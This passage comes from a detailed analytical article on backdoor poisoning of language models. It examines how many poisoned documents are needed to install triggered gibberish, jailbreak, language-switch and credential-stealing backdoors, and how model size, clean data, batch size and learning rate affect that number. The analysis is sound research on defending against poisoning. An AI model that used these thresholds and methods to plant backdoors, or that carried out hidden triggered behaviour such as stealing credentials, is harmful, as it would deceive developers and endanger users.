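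The smallest number of poisoned documents that worked was 250, but the researchers tested nothing between 100 and 250, so the minimum could be lower. For the larger models, it may be much closer to 100. In Anthropic's charts, the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters begin to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with 100 may have ended just before the attack would have worked. The smallest models needed roughly 150 to 250.

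### The training curves

Souly and colleagues also compared how quickly the models learned the backdoor, measured by the proportion of training completed. Halfway through a run with 250 poisoned documents, every model has seen about 125 of them, but the smallest has processed about 6 billion tokens of clean text and the largest about 130 billion. If clean text weakened the effect of the poisoned documents, the largest model should learn the backdoor much later in its run.

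With 500 documents, there was no such lag. According to Anthropic's description of the curves, models of all four sizes behaved normally until 20 to 25% of the way through training. The trigger's effect then grew steeply, at about the same time in every model, and most of the growth was over by 55%. At the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by 355 to 460. The ranges across the three seeds overlapped so much that the sizes were hard to tell apart.

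The curves for 250 documents are less uniform:

| Parameters | Point at which the effect began to grow | Poisoned documents seen by then | Tokens processed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | about 75% of training | about 190 | about 9 billion |
| 2 billion | about 45% | about 110 | about 18 billion |
| 7 billion | about 55–60% | about 140–150 | about 80 billion |
| 13 billion | about 55–60% | about 140–150 | about 150 billion |

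The smallest model was the slowest to learn the backdoor and ended with the weakest effect, a rise of about 240, although it had the highest poisoned share of the four. Dilution alone would produce the opposite pattern. The paper's title describes the number of documents needed as "near-constant" because it varied by less than a factor of two while the corpus grew by a factor of about 22.

The final heights of the curves are weaker evidence than the points at which they rise. For the 2-billion-parameter model with 250 documents and the standard corpus, one of Anthropic's charts shows perplexity rising by 410 to 520 late in training. Another shows total perplexity after the trigger of about 200 to 320, which is less than the increase alone in the first chart. Both results are far above the cut-off, so the attack worked by either measure, but such numbers are a poor basis for concluding that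 one model size learned the backdoor more thoroughly than another.

### Separating model size from clean text

The comparison between model sizes can't rule out that clean text weakens the backdoor and larger models learn fast enough to make up for it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, citing Bowen and colleagues (2024), who found larger models more susceptible to poisoning during post-training. They suggest that greater size may help the attack if clean data weakens it at least a little.

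The distinction matters most for small models trained far beyond the Chinchilla ratio, which get the extra clean text without the extra parameters.

The runs with half and double the usual amount of text are a direct test of this, since the model stays the same size while the corpus grows fourfold. In Anthropic's charts, the backdoor appears after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the 600-million-parameter model and about 100 to 200 in the 2-billion-parameter model, with roughly the same number needed in all three corpora. If the requirement grew in proportion to the corpus, the longest runs would have needed four times as many poisoned documents as the shortest, which the charts clearly rule out. If it grew with the square root of the corpus, they would have needed twice as many, and that difference would probably be visible too.

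The experiment could miss a weaker dependence on corpus size. If the requirement grew with the fifth root of the corpus, for example, a fourfold increase in clean text would raise it by only about a third, which is well within the spread of those ranges. Training a small model on 1,000 times as much text, however, would raise it about fourfold. The experiment shows that any dilution is slight between half and double the Chinchilla amount, but it can't rule out dilution entirely.

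For the two larger sizes, comparing the runs with 250 and 500 poisoned documents comes closest to a test at constant model size. Both runs use the same corpus. By the time a 13-billion-parameter model has seen 125 poisoned documents, it has processed about 130 billion tokens in the 250-document run and 65 billion in the 500-document run. The backdoor begins to appear at nearly the same count of poisoned documents in both. However, the comparison covers only a twofold difference in clean text, and the 250-document model is also further along in training when it reaches a given count, which might affect how well it learns.

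### Language switching in Pythia models

Souly and colleagues tested a much wider range of poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 5%, on Pythia-6.9B, which they poisoned to make it switch from English to German. Training the model from scratch for every rate would have been too expensive, so they resumed training from the halfway point and mixed in poisoned samples from there. They could closely match the original procedure because Pythia's developers had released intermediate versions of the model along with the internal state of the training program.

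All of these runs were the same length, so a lower poisoning rate also meant fewer poisoned samples by the end, as in the sweep by Zhang and colleagues. But Souly and colleagues also tested the models during training, so they could compare them after equal numbers of poisoned samples. A model trained at a 5% rate sees 300 poisoned samples within about six gradient steps, while one trained at 0.1% takes about 300 steps and sees around 50 times as much clean text. If dilution were strong over this range, the second model would have a much weaker backdoor after the same 300 samples.

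In the experiments, models trained on the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, regardless of the poisoning rate. The main exception was that putting many poisoned samples in the same batch made each one less effective.

The paper isn't consistent about how these runs worked. The description of the method gives 100 training steps, but the results refer to 300. In the mixtures listed, poisoned samples make up 10% to 50% of each poisoned batch, and a poisoned batch appears at every step, every second step or every fifth step. Poison would therefore make up 2% to 50% of all samples, not the 0.1% to 5% that the paper reports. The researchers may have defined the rate differently or included runs that they don't list. These details don't affect the overlap between the curves, but they do affect how much clean text the model saw alongside the poison.

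Even 300 steps cover only about 630 million tokens, or 0.2% of a full Pythia run. In the 72-model experiment, by contrast, clean text separated the poisoned documents throughout pretraining. The Pythia runs therefore extend the result to a second behaviour, a second model family and a wider range of rates, but only over a very short stretch of training.

A related experiment varied how much clean text the model had seen before it was poisoned. The researchers took Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps, or about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens, and trained each version on a few batches containing only poisoned samples. They used the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) for all three. Every version had a high attack success rate after four batches, so the extra clean training had not made the model harder to poison. A real attacker could hardly arrange four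 such batches in a row.

Souly and colleagues also looked for an equation to describe the Pythia results. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through many possible formulas for a simple one that fits the data. It arrived at

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

where β stands for the amount of poison. The formula has no term for the size of the dataset. The paper defines β as the number of poisoned samples, but the formula gives a success rate of about 14% at β = 1 and 90% at β = 4, which would mean that four samples were enough. The numbers make more sense if β counts full batches, as in the experiment just described. Four batches would be about 4,100 samples.

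The equation's lack of a term for dataset size thus probably reflects the runs it was fitted to, which used three versions of one model with a fourfold difference in earlier clean text between them. Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas can fit equally well within the range they studied, and that small changes to the data or the permitted operations can produce a different one. The equation summarizes those runs but is a poor basis for predicting results with a corpus 100 times larger.

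### Limits of the study and how others reported them

Souly and colleagues say they explored only a narrow subset of backdoors. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they say they did not demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack. Anthropic adds that it remains unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow beyond 13 billion parameters.

The paper concludes in its discussion that attacks become easier as models scale up, because larger corpora give an attacker more places to publish while the number of documents needed stays nearly the same. The experiments support only the claim about the number of documents, and only for simple backdoors over the sizes tested. The claim that attackers have more places to publish is plausible, but it concerns how developers collect and filter text, which none of the 72 runs tested.

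Some of the publicity made even broader claims. The headline of Anthropic's account, which meetpateltech shared on the discussion site Hacker News as *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size*, has no qualification, although the main text refers to simple backdoors, low-stakes behaviours and its own experimental setup. A short Oxford summary of the paper by Souly and colleagues, written by two of its co-authors, also describes the vulnerability as holding "regardless of model size or training data volume", although its next sentence names the sizes compared.

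Press coverage was mixed. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* mentioned the failed runs with 100 documents and called the current risk low in a heading. heise online's *Data Poison in LLMs* opened by saying that the study "refutes an old security assumption". That is fair if the assumption is that every attack needs a fixed percentage of poisoned documents, since one good counterexample is enough to refute it, but the study does not show that percentages never matter.

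Research papers also contain errors about the study. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) cites it as evidence that a small number of samples compromises "frontier models", the most capable available. None of the models in the study was close to that capable. The largest pretrained model had 13 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the commercial model that the researchers fine-tuned, was already several generations old in 2025.

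### Later tests and criticism

The paper appeared as a preprint, before peer review. By October 2026 there seemed to be no published replication of its 72 runs. The obvious obstacle is cost, but a group with less money could repeat the most informative part, the runs with 600 million parameters. These runs account for less than 1% of the total computation and include three corpus sizes for a single model.

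Later pretraining studies have mostly addressed other questions. Halder and colleagues measured general damage rather than backdoors, and Hu and colleagues never varied corpus size. Their study also isn't fully independent of the one that reported the near-constant result, since Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on both. When Hu and colleagues cite that result, they limit it to "simpler payloads" than their own.

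*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parameters. The 72 models were all dense, so every token passed through the whole network. In a mixture of experts, the poisoned documents might train only a few of the experts, and a triggered prompt might or might not reach the same ones. The published runs can't show whether this raises or lowers the number of poisoned documents needed.

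Another objection is that the result is unsurprising. On Hacker News, a commenter called SoftTalker argued that the size of the training set is irrelevant if the trigger occurs only in the poisoned documents, because no clean text teaches the model anything different about it. This explains the result more than it criticizes it. If this is right, the fixed count should fail for behaviours that clean text contradicts, and the 72 runs would provide no evidence about those behaviours because they all used a trigger that occurred only in the poisoned documents.

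The closest independent test of whether poisoning depends on the number or the share of poisoned examples comes from fine-tuning. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to steal the user's credentials once the date reached a chosen year, without mentioning it in its reply. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

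The attack never reached that level with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the training data. Success was common with about 1,000 or more. When the researchers grouped the runs by poisoned share instead, they found no steady trend. These results, for a harmful and fairly complicated behaviour, agree with Souly and colleagues' finding that the count is a better predictor than the share.

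The agreement is looser than it sounds, however. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so weak dilution would be hard to detect, as in the half-and-double runs. Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. With one mixture, four runs that differed only in their seeds had success rates between 23% and 99.7%. The threshold was also at least three times the 250 documents that sufficed for gibberish. Fine-tuning and pretraining differ too much for the exact ratio to be meaningful, but the gap shows that 250 isn't a general constant.

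Pallakonda and colleagues also found that the share of poisoned examples does affect how well a model confines the malicious action to requests containing the trigger. Among models with an installed backdoor, 31 of 36 misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary requests when clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. This doesn't affect the 250-document result, because web-scale pretraining data will never come close to being mostly poisoned. But it suggests that clean data can teach a model when not to perform a behaviour, even if it does little to weaken the behaviour itself.

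Draganov and colleagues, by contrast, found an attack whose effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. They fine-tuned models on short answers that another model had written while instructed to love a particular target, such as Catholicism, and then removed every visible reference to the target. Models trained on these answers still began to name the target as their favourite. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples shifted the model about as much as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which had the same 40% share of poisoned examples.

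Draganov and colleagues contrast this result with the near-constant one. It is an exception to the idea that poisoning in general depends on the number of poisoned examples, but it isn't a failed replication, because almost everything about the attack is different. The poison makes up a large part of a small fine-tuning set, and each example carries only a faint trace of the target. These runs also had no trigger, so the model's preference has to show in its answers to ordinary questions, and the clean examples can influence those answers too.

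## What the required number depends on

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the behaviour it is meant to produce. For example, the number differs between gibberish output and the credential theft that Pallakonda and colleagues tested. It also depends on settings the developer chooses, such as the batch size and learning rate. It is also unclear whether documents are the right unit to count.

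### Documents, tokens or gradient steps

Each additional poisoned document gives the model one more example of the trigger paired with the behaviour. It also increases the number of poisoned tokens and, usually, the number of gradient steps that contain any poison. In the 72 pretraining runs by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned documents had the same average length and were placed at random positions, so all three quantities rose together.

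In those runs, the number of poisoned documents was almost the same as the number of gradient steps that included one. If the batches were as large as Pythia's, a run on 12 billion tokens had about 5,700 steps, and 250 poisoned documents scattered at random would have landed in about 245 different steps. In the run on 260 billion tokens, nearly every poisoned document would have been the only one in its step.

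Comparing studies with longer and shorter documents is a rough way to separate the effect of document count from that of token count. The two middle rows of the table are based on an assumed length of 200 tokens for each poisoned conversation that Zhang and colleagues used. The last row shows the smallest budget that Hu and colleagues tried.

| Behaviour | Poisoned documents | Tokens per document | Poisoned tokens | Result |
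|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 100 | 1,680 | 168,000 | failed |
| Gibberish | 250 | 1,680 | 420,000 | worked |
| Gibberish, in a finished chatbot | about 500 | 200 (assumed) | 100,000 | no clear effect |
| Gibberish, in a finished chatbot | about 5,000 | 200 (assumed) | 1 million | clear effect |
| Attacker's command, in a finished agent | 2,500 | about 200 | about 500,000 | 1.4% of prompts, with 32 attempts each |

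The two gibberish studies found consistent thresholds in tokens, between 168,000 and 420,000 in one and between 100,000 and 1 million in the other. Their document counts seem to disagree, since about 500 short documents had no clear effect and 250 long ones were enough.

The studies differ in too many other ways to show that tokens are the better unit. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the behaviour had to carry over to a new chat format and survive post-training. Either requirement could raise the number of documents needed, even if documents were the right unit. The agent study doesn't show which unit is better either, because its behaviour was harder to learn and also had to survive post-training.

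The tokens in a poisoned document also may not all count equally. Only the start of a gibberish passage depends on the trigger. After a few dozen random tokens, the model can use the gibberish itself to predict that more will follow, so the rest of a long passage may teach it little about the trigger. If so, a document twice as long would do much less to teach the trigger than two documents of the original length.

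A direct test would keep the behaviour and the total number of poisoned tokens fixed while changing the document length, for example by comparing 250 documents of 1,680 tokens with 2,500 documents of 168 tokens. None of these studies did this.

### Packing poison into fewer batches

The Pythia experiments come closer to separating the effect of poisoned samples from the effect of gradient steps. Souly and colleagues tested poisoned batches at densities of 10%, 25% and 50%, or about 102, 256 and 512 poisoned samples per batch. A model could therefore train on about 1,000 poisoned samples in ten steps at 10% density, four steps at 25% or two steps at 50%.

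At any given density, models needed about the same number of poisoned samples whether the poisoned batches came one after another or with four clean batches in between. As density increased, the attack needed more poisoned samples to work, because each poisoned batch contained more of them and the number of gradient steps required fell only slightly. Across the densities tested, the number of poisoned steps predicts success better than the number of poisoned samples.

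Souly and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for further work, that a model has to take a certain number of "sequential gradient steps" on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. "Sequential" seems to mean that each step must update a model already changed by the earlier ones. The steps don't have to be consecutive, because clean batches between them did not hinder the attack.

This is plausible because all the corrections in a batch are computed from the same version of the model. Five hundred poisoned samples in one batch, with the same trigger and the same change of language, produce very similar corrections, so most of them repeat what the first hundred contributed. If the samples are spread over several steps, each new group corrects whatever the model still gets wrong after the previous update.

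How densely poisoned samples are packed into batches hardly matters for a realistic attack on pretraining. An attacker with a few hundred documents in a web-scale corpus will almost never have two in one batch, and Souly and colleagues don't expect the density effect to appear in practice. However, sample counts from experiments that use concentrated poison may overstate how many an attacker would need if the samples were spread out.

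### Larger batches

Larger batches also dilute each poisoned document, because each training update averages the gradients from every sequence in the batch. A single poisoned sequence in a batch of 1,024 contributes about a thousandth of the average, and doubling the batch size halves that share.

*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) tested the effect of batch size on models that write short descriptions of program code. With 0.1% of the training examples poisoned, the average attack success rate fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at 32. The paper attributes this to smaller batches giving the model more updates that involve poison, with less interference from clean examples.

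The second half of that explanation is more convincing. The paper illustrates its argument with 10 poisoned examples among 10,000. At a batch size of 32, this makes about 310 batches, so the 10 examples would nearly always land in different batches. The number of poisoned updates would barely change, but each poisoned example would make up only 1/32 of its update. Larger batches also mean fewer updates in total, and the quality of the models' ordinary summaries fell too. Some of the decline may therefore come from less effective training.

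*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that the minimum number of poisoned examples seems to depend on the batch size. Its experiments fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to reply in German to one particular person. With 100,000 clean examples and a batch size of 128, the behaviour appeared with 500 poisoned examples but not with 400.

With 500 poisoned examples, just above the minimum, adding clean data weakened the behaviour once the average batch held less than one poisoned example. With 1,500, adding up to 400,000 clean examples did not weaken it, and the highest rate of German replies in each run stayed between 42% and 62%. With 400,000 clean examples, the average batch held only 0.48 poisoned examples, so one per batch can't be a general requirement. There were only two runs per setting, but the pattern makes sense if clean data matters mainly when the attacker has barely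 enough poisoned examples.

With the training set size fixed, the rate of German replies first rose and then fell as the poisoned share increased.

### Fine-tuning on randomly mixed data

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so experimenters can vary the amount of clean data over a wider range. Souly and colleagues varied it a hundredfold in fine-tuning, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, whereas in pretraining they varied it fourfold for a single model size. They could also study a jailbreak backdoor in fine-tuning, because the models they started from had already learned to refuse harmful requests.

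The main fine-tuning experiment used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training data mixed ordinary instructions with two kinds of harmful request, always in equal numbers. Requests with the trigger came with harmful answers, and requests without it came with refusals. The model went through the data once, in batches of 32. The experimenters repeated each setting five times and reported the median.

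The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, and making the dataset 100 times larger had little effect. The models still refused harmful requests that had no trigger or one similar to the real trigger. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of triggered requests. It behaved normally on all the untriggered prompts and on 93% of those with a similar trigger.

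The larger datasets, however, added ordinary instructions but no extra refusals, because the number of refusals matched the number of poisoned examples. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated text hardly dilutes the backdoor, but it didn't test the effect of adding 100,000 refusals.

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a similar result on the same task, but it needed more poisoned examples than Llama. Souly and colleagues couldn't determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. The service may have used a different learning rate or adjusted only a small part of the model, or the difference in model size may have contributed.

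They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers. With each dataset, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest. The batch size was 1, so the number of poisoned examples was also the number of gradient steps that included one. The result for the largest dataset is the least certain because most of its settings had only one run. The clean data was all English questions and answers, which made it far less varied than a pretraining corpus.

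A separate group found the same pattern with another backdoor. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned models to agree to harmful requests that contained a trigger, with no harmful answers in the training data. Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters often went on to write the harmful answer, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to agree and then stop. For the Llama models, the attack's success rose sharply and levelled off at around 50 poisoned examples, with little difference between datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples. The experiment included a refusal for every poisoned example, as did the main Llama experiment of Souly and colleagues, so neither tests the effect of additional refusals.

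The table compares the fine-tuning results. The studies define success differently, so only large differences between the rows mean much.

| Behaviour | Model | Poisoned examples needed | Size of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | about 17–20 for 50% success (from a fitted curve) | 1,000–100,000 |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | Llama, 1 and 8 billion parameters | about 50 | 1,000–10,000 |
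| Answering in German after a trigger | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50–90 for 80% success | 1,000–100,000 |
| Answering one person in German | Qwen3-8B | about 500 | about 100,000 |
| Stealing credentials | Qwen3-4B | at least 750 for 90% success | about 1,500–6,400 |

The required number differs by a factor of about 40 between the first row and the last, although the last row has one of the smaller datasets. The complexity of the behaviour probably explains some of this difference, but not all of it. Both German-language backdoors are simple, yet one took several times as many examples as the other. The models, batch sizes and training methods also differed.

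### Learning rate

Souly and colleagues tested the effect of the learning rate (the size of each step) on the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 1,000 examples in total. OpenAI's service lets customers scale the learning rate by a multiplier. At a multiplier of 16, the attack passed 80% success with 20 poisoned examples, but it needed 90 at a multiplier of 1.

The attacker needed 4.5 times as many examples when the learning rate was 16 times lower. If only the total distance moved by the poisoned steps mattered, the number would have risen sixteenfold, from 20 to 320. Even so, the learning rate had a larger effect here than the dataset size, since the number needed stayed between 50 and 90 when the dataset size changed a hundredfold.

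Lower learning rates also required more poison in experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 10,000 examples in total. When the poisoned examples were mixed in at random, a learning rate that fell steadily during fine-tuning gave much the same results as a constant one. The decline mattered more when all the poison came at the end, when the learning rate was lowest.

The effect was weaker in the Pythia models. Souly and colleagues repeated their test on three versions from different points in pretraining, this time giving each its original learning rate. All three still needed roughly the same number of poisoned batches to reach a high success rate, although the results were noisier for the earliest version, which had a higher learning rate. These batches contained only poisoned examples, so the model may have learned the behaviour too quickly for the learning rate to make much difference.

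A low learning rate would be an awkward defence because it also slows down everything the developer wants the model to learn. It matters more because it complicates comparisons between models. Developers commonly use lower learning rates and larger batches for larger models, and both might raise the number of poisoned documents needed. A count that stays constant up to 13 billion parameters could therefore change at larger sizes for reasons unrelated to the amount of clean text.

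### Formulas fitted to the results

Souly and colleagues used symbolic regression on the fine-tuning results as well as on the Pythia runs. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the program arrived at

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the number of poisoned ones. The exponent, −0.86^β, means the negative of 0.86 raised to the power β. It shrinks towards zero as β grows, so n has less and less influence on the result.

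To find how many poisoned examples give a 50% success rate, set ASR to 0.5, divide by 0.86 and take natural logarithms:

0.86^β · ln n = ln(0.86 / 0.5) ≈ 0.542

Solving for β gives

β = ln(ln n / 0.542) / 0.151

where 0.151 is −ln 0.86. For n = 1,000, ln n is 6.91 and β is about 17. For n = 100,000, ln n is 11.51 and β is about 20. A hundredfold increase in the dataset raises the requirement by only three or four examples.

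β grows as log log n. Squaring n doubles ln n, and each doubling of ln n adds about 4.6 examples to β. By the formula, increasing n from a thousand to a million would add about 4.6 examples, and increasing it from a million to a trillion would add another 4.6.

The success rates at fixed values of β show where the size of the dataset matters most:

| Poisoned examples | ASR at n = 1,000 | ASR at n = 100,000 |
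|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% |

With 10 poisoned examples, the attack is nearly three times as successful in the small dataset as in the large one, but there is almost no difference with 40. This resembles the result in *Homeopathic Learning*, where extra clean data weakened a backdoor that had barely enough poison but not one that had plenty.

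The requirement varies at least as much when measured by the number of gradient steps that contain poisoned examples. With batches of 32, a dataset of 1,000 examples takes about 31 steps, and 17 poisoned examples would fall in about 13 of them. In the dataset of 100,000, the 20 poisoned examples would almost always fall in 20 different steps.

The formula's predicted success rate levels off at 86% as β grows, but the model with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 reached 96%. The formula is therefore better for estimating where the attack begins to work than how well it eventually works.

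For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the fitted formula is

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

With a base of exactly 0.9, the published formula gives 80% success at about 32 poisoned examples for n = 1,000 and 37 for n = 100,000, well below the 50 to 90 in the experiments. Rounding may explain the difference, since a base of 0.94 would also round to 0.9 and would give about 54 and 63 examples. The published formula is too imprecise to reproduce the experimental numbers, but it has the same log log n growth as the formula for Llama.

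Souly and colleagues had the program select the simplest formula that included the success rate, the number of poisoned examples and the dataset size, n. Because this rule required n, the presence of n in the two fine-tuning formulas is not independent evidence that dataset size matters. The researchers call the results scaling "trends" rather than laws.

The choice of formula makes a large difference outside the range of the experiments. Like log log n, formulas based on log n or a small power of n can give 17 poisoned examples at n = 1,000 and 20 at n = 100,000. At a trillion examples, the requirement would be about 26 under log log n, 32 under log n, and 38 under the small power of n. All three numbers are tiny, but a trillion is ten million times the largest dataset in the experiment, and fine-tuning examples aren't equivalent to pretraining documents.

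The Pythia formula leaves out n, which conflicts with the stated selection rule. If β is the number of fully poisoned batches, as seems very likely, 50% success takes about two batches, or 2,100 samples. Only the data behind the fit could confirm this. Until it is confirmed, the formula can't be used to estimate how many scattered documents an attacker would need.

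## Why clean text does not dilute a triggered behaviour

A model learns nothing about a trigger from clean text that never contains it. This is the core of the explanation, and the Hacker News commenter who called the fixed count unsurprising had recognised it. In an idealised model, it follows from simple arithmetic. In a real training run, the poisoned documents must also supply enough exposures for the model to learn the behaviour, and the clean text in between must not erase it. The evidence for both conditions is mostly indirect.

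### Counting examples in a shared context

Suppose that k poisoned documents and m clean ones contain the same context, and that the poisoned ones continue it in one way and the clean ones in another. If the model gives the poisoned continuation a probability p, its total loss in this context is

loss = −k ln p − m ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest where its derivative, −k/p + m/(1 − p), equals zero, which gives

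p = k / (k + m)

A model that fitted its training data perfectly would therefore reproduce the proportions in which the two continuations occur. Text in other contexts doesn't enter the formula, so adding more of it doesn't change p. If no clean document contains the trigger, m is 0 and p is 1, whether the corpus has 12 billion tokens or 260 billion.

The table applies the formula to 250 poisoned documents, assuming that clean documents also average 1,680 tokens.

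| Clean documents that share the context | m at 12 billion tokens | Poisoned share | m at 260 billion tokens | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 7 | 97% | 155 | 62% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 71 | 78% | about 1,550 | 14% |
| 1 in 3,000 | about 2,400 | 9.5% | about 52,000 | 0.5% |

Accuracy-degrading poisoning is like the last row. Suppose an attacker publishes favourable film reviews labelled "unfavourable". Clean documents contain favourable reviews with the correct label, and their number grows with the corpus. To keep a 9.5% share in the larger corpus, the attacker would need about 5,400 documents instead of 250. Even then, a model that always chose the most probable label would choose the correct one, because it would still be in the majority. Changing the model's answer would take more than 52,000 documents. An attacker who wants to change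 a model's beliefs about a topic that clean text also covers faces the same problem, because m is large.

### From training examples to new prompts

The formula treats all contexts that contain the trigger as the same. In practice, the backdoor planted by Souly and colleagues also worked in texts the models had never seen, so the models must have learned to predict gibberish from the trigger rather than from the text around it.

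Clean text can help with this because it contains huge amounts of ordinary writing that continues normally, which leaves the trigger as the only reliable sign that gibberish will follow. *Homeopathic Learning* shows how much this contrast can matter. The poisoned examples for its German-language backdoor were lists of numbers addressed to a user with a particular first name. A copy of the model had written them while instructed to answer in German, but the lists themselves contained no German. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists alone never answered in German. When 100,000 clean lists for other users were added, it answered in German to 72% of prompts with that name and to none of the others.

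Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the difference. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. When general instructions replaced the clean lists, the model again produced no German.

The same paper offers a simple regression model as a possible explanation. If every training example has both the trigger and the number-list format, the model can't tell which of them predicts the behaviour. Clean lists without the trigger settle the question. With k poisoned examples and r clean ones, the strength of the backdoor is

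L = 1 / (1 + c/k + c/(a + qr))

where q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the pull towards the original model. This pull has the same effect as adding a examples of the format and c examples of the trigger, all without the behaviour. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

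As r grows, L approaches k / (k + c). This is the earlier formula with c in place of m, so the limit depends on the number of poisoned examples, not the amount of clean data. Pretraining has plenty of contrast from the start, so a model of this kind would already be close to the limit, and more clean text would hardly change L.

However, the limit stays fixed only if c is constant. If the pull towards the original model grew in proportion to the amount of training, c would grow too, and the poisoned share would matter again. Regression has no training steps, so it can't show which case applies to a language model.

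### Learning and forgetting during training

In the simplest picture of learning, each exposure to a poisoned document closes a fixed fraction b of the gap between the model's current behaviour and the poisoned one. After k exposures, the strength of the behaviour is

w = 1 − (1 − b)^k

With b = 1%, it would reach 63% after 100 documents and 92% after 250. This formula doesn't include the amount of clean text either, but only because it assumes that clean steps have no effect on the behaviour. Whether they have an effect depends on how the gradients overlap.

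The gradient of a text lists how much its loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. A step on text A with learning rate η changes the loss on text B by approximately

−η (g_A · g_B)

where g_A and g_B are the two gradients. The product in brackets is their overlap: multiply the two entries for each parameter and add up the results. If the overlap is positive, learning A also helps with B. If it is negative, learning A interferes with B, and if it is zero, B is unaffected.

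Suppose a model has two parameters and the poisoned text has the gradient (0, 2). A poisoned step lowers the poisoned loss by 4η. A clean text with the gradient (3, 0) has no overlap with the poisoned gradient, so it leaves the poisoned loss unchanged. If the clean gradient is (3, −0.1) instead, the overlap is −0.2, so each clean step raises the poisoned loss by 0.2η, and 20 clean steps undo one poisoned step. With batches the size of Pythia's, 250 poisoned documents are about 23 steps apart in a run on 12 billion tokens and about 500 in a run on 260 billion. Even a very small opposing overlap could therefore prevent the largest model from learning the behaviour.

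A rare trigger keeps the overlap low because some parameters matter only when it is present. Many models store a separate list of numbers for each token. If a token doesn't occur in a batch, and the model doesn't also use that token's list to predict output, the batch produces no gradient for the list. Clean text also produces no gradient for a unit in the network that it never activates. If a model detected the trigger through such parameters, training on clean text would leave its detector largely intact.

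Other parameters are shared, because a model uses much of the same machinery to write gibberish as to write English, and clean text changes these parameters at every step. The overlap is therefore probably small but not zero, and some measurements of rare content do show clean text weakening it. Souly and colleagues measured attack success, not gradients, so low overlap remains a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of their results.

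Their results do suggest that forgetting is slow. Suppose that the effect of each exposure halves after H clean steps. If the exposures are evenly spread over S steps, the number still effective at the end is

k × (H / (S ln 2)) × (1 − 2^(−S/H))

For 250 poisoned documents, this gives:

| Steps for an exposure to lose half its effect | Effective exposures after 12 billion tokens | Effective exposures after 260 billion tokens |
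|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 207 | 29 |
| 100,000 | 245 | 168 |

Since 100 documents were not enough, we assume the 13-billion-parameter model needed at least 100 effective exposures. The half-life must then have been about 40,000 steps or more. This estimate is rough because larger models may learn more from each exposure, and forgetting may not follow a half-life.

One of the Pythia experiments is consistent with low overlap. Poisoning had lowered near-trigger accuracy, which recovered quickly when training continued on clean text, while the response to the trigger itself faded slowly. Clean text contains many unfamiliar phrases followed by normal writing, which would correct a general reaction to odd phrases but have much less effect on the response to the exact trigger.

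### What the behaviour costs on clean text

A model's loss on clean text depends only on its predictions in clean contexts. If the poison changes the model's predictions only after a trigger that never occurs in clean text, the clean loss stays the same, so training on clean text creates no pressure to unlearn the behaviour.

A model with one adjustable quantity, the strength w of the poisoned behaviour, makes the difference from accuracy-degrading poisoning clear. Let the loss be hw²/2 on clean text and (1 − w)²/2 on poisoned text, where h is how sharply clean text penalises the behaviour. If poison makes up a fraction f of the data, the average loss is lowest at

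w = f / (f + (1 − f)h)

If h is 1, w equals f and the clean loss rises by f²/2, so the damage grows with the square of the poisoned fraction, as in the theorem by Halder and colleagues. If h is 0, w is 1 for any fraction above zero, and the clean loss doesn't rise. At f = 0.00016%, the poisoned share in the largest run with 250 documents, even h = 0.000001 would still allow a strength of 62%.

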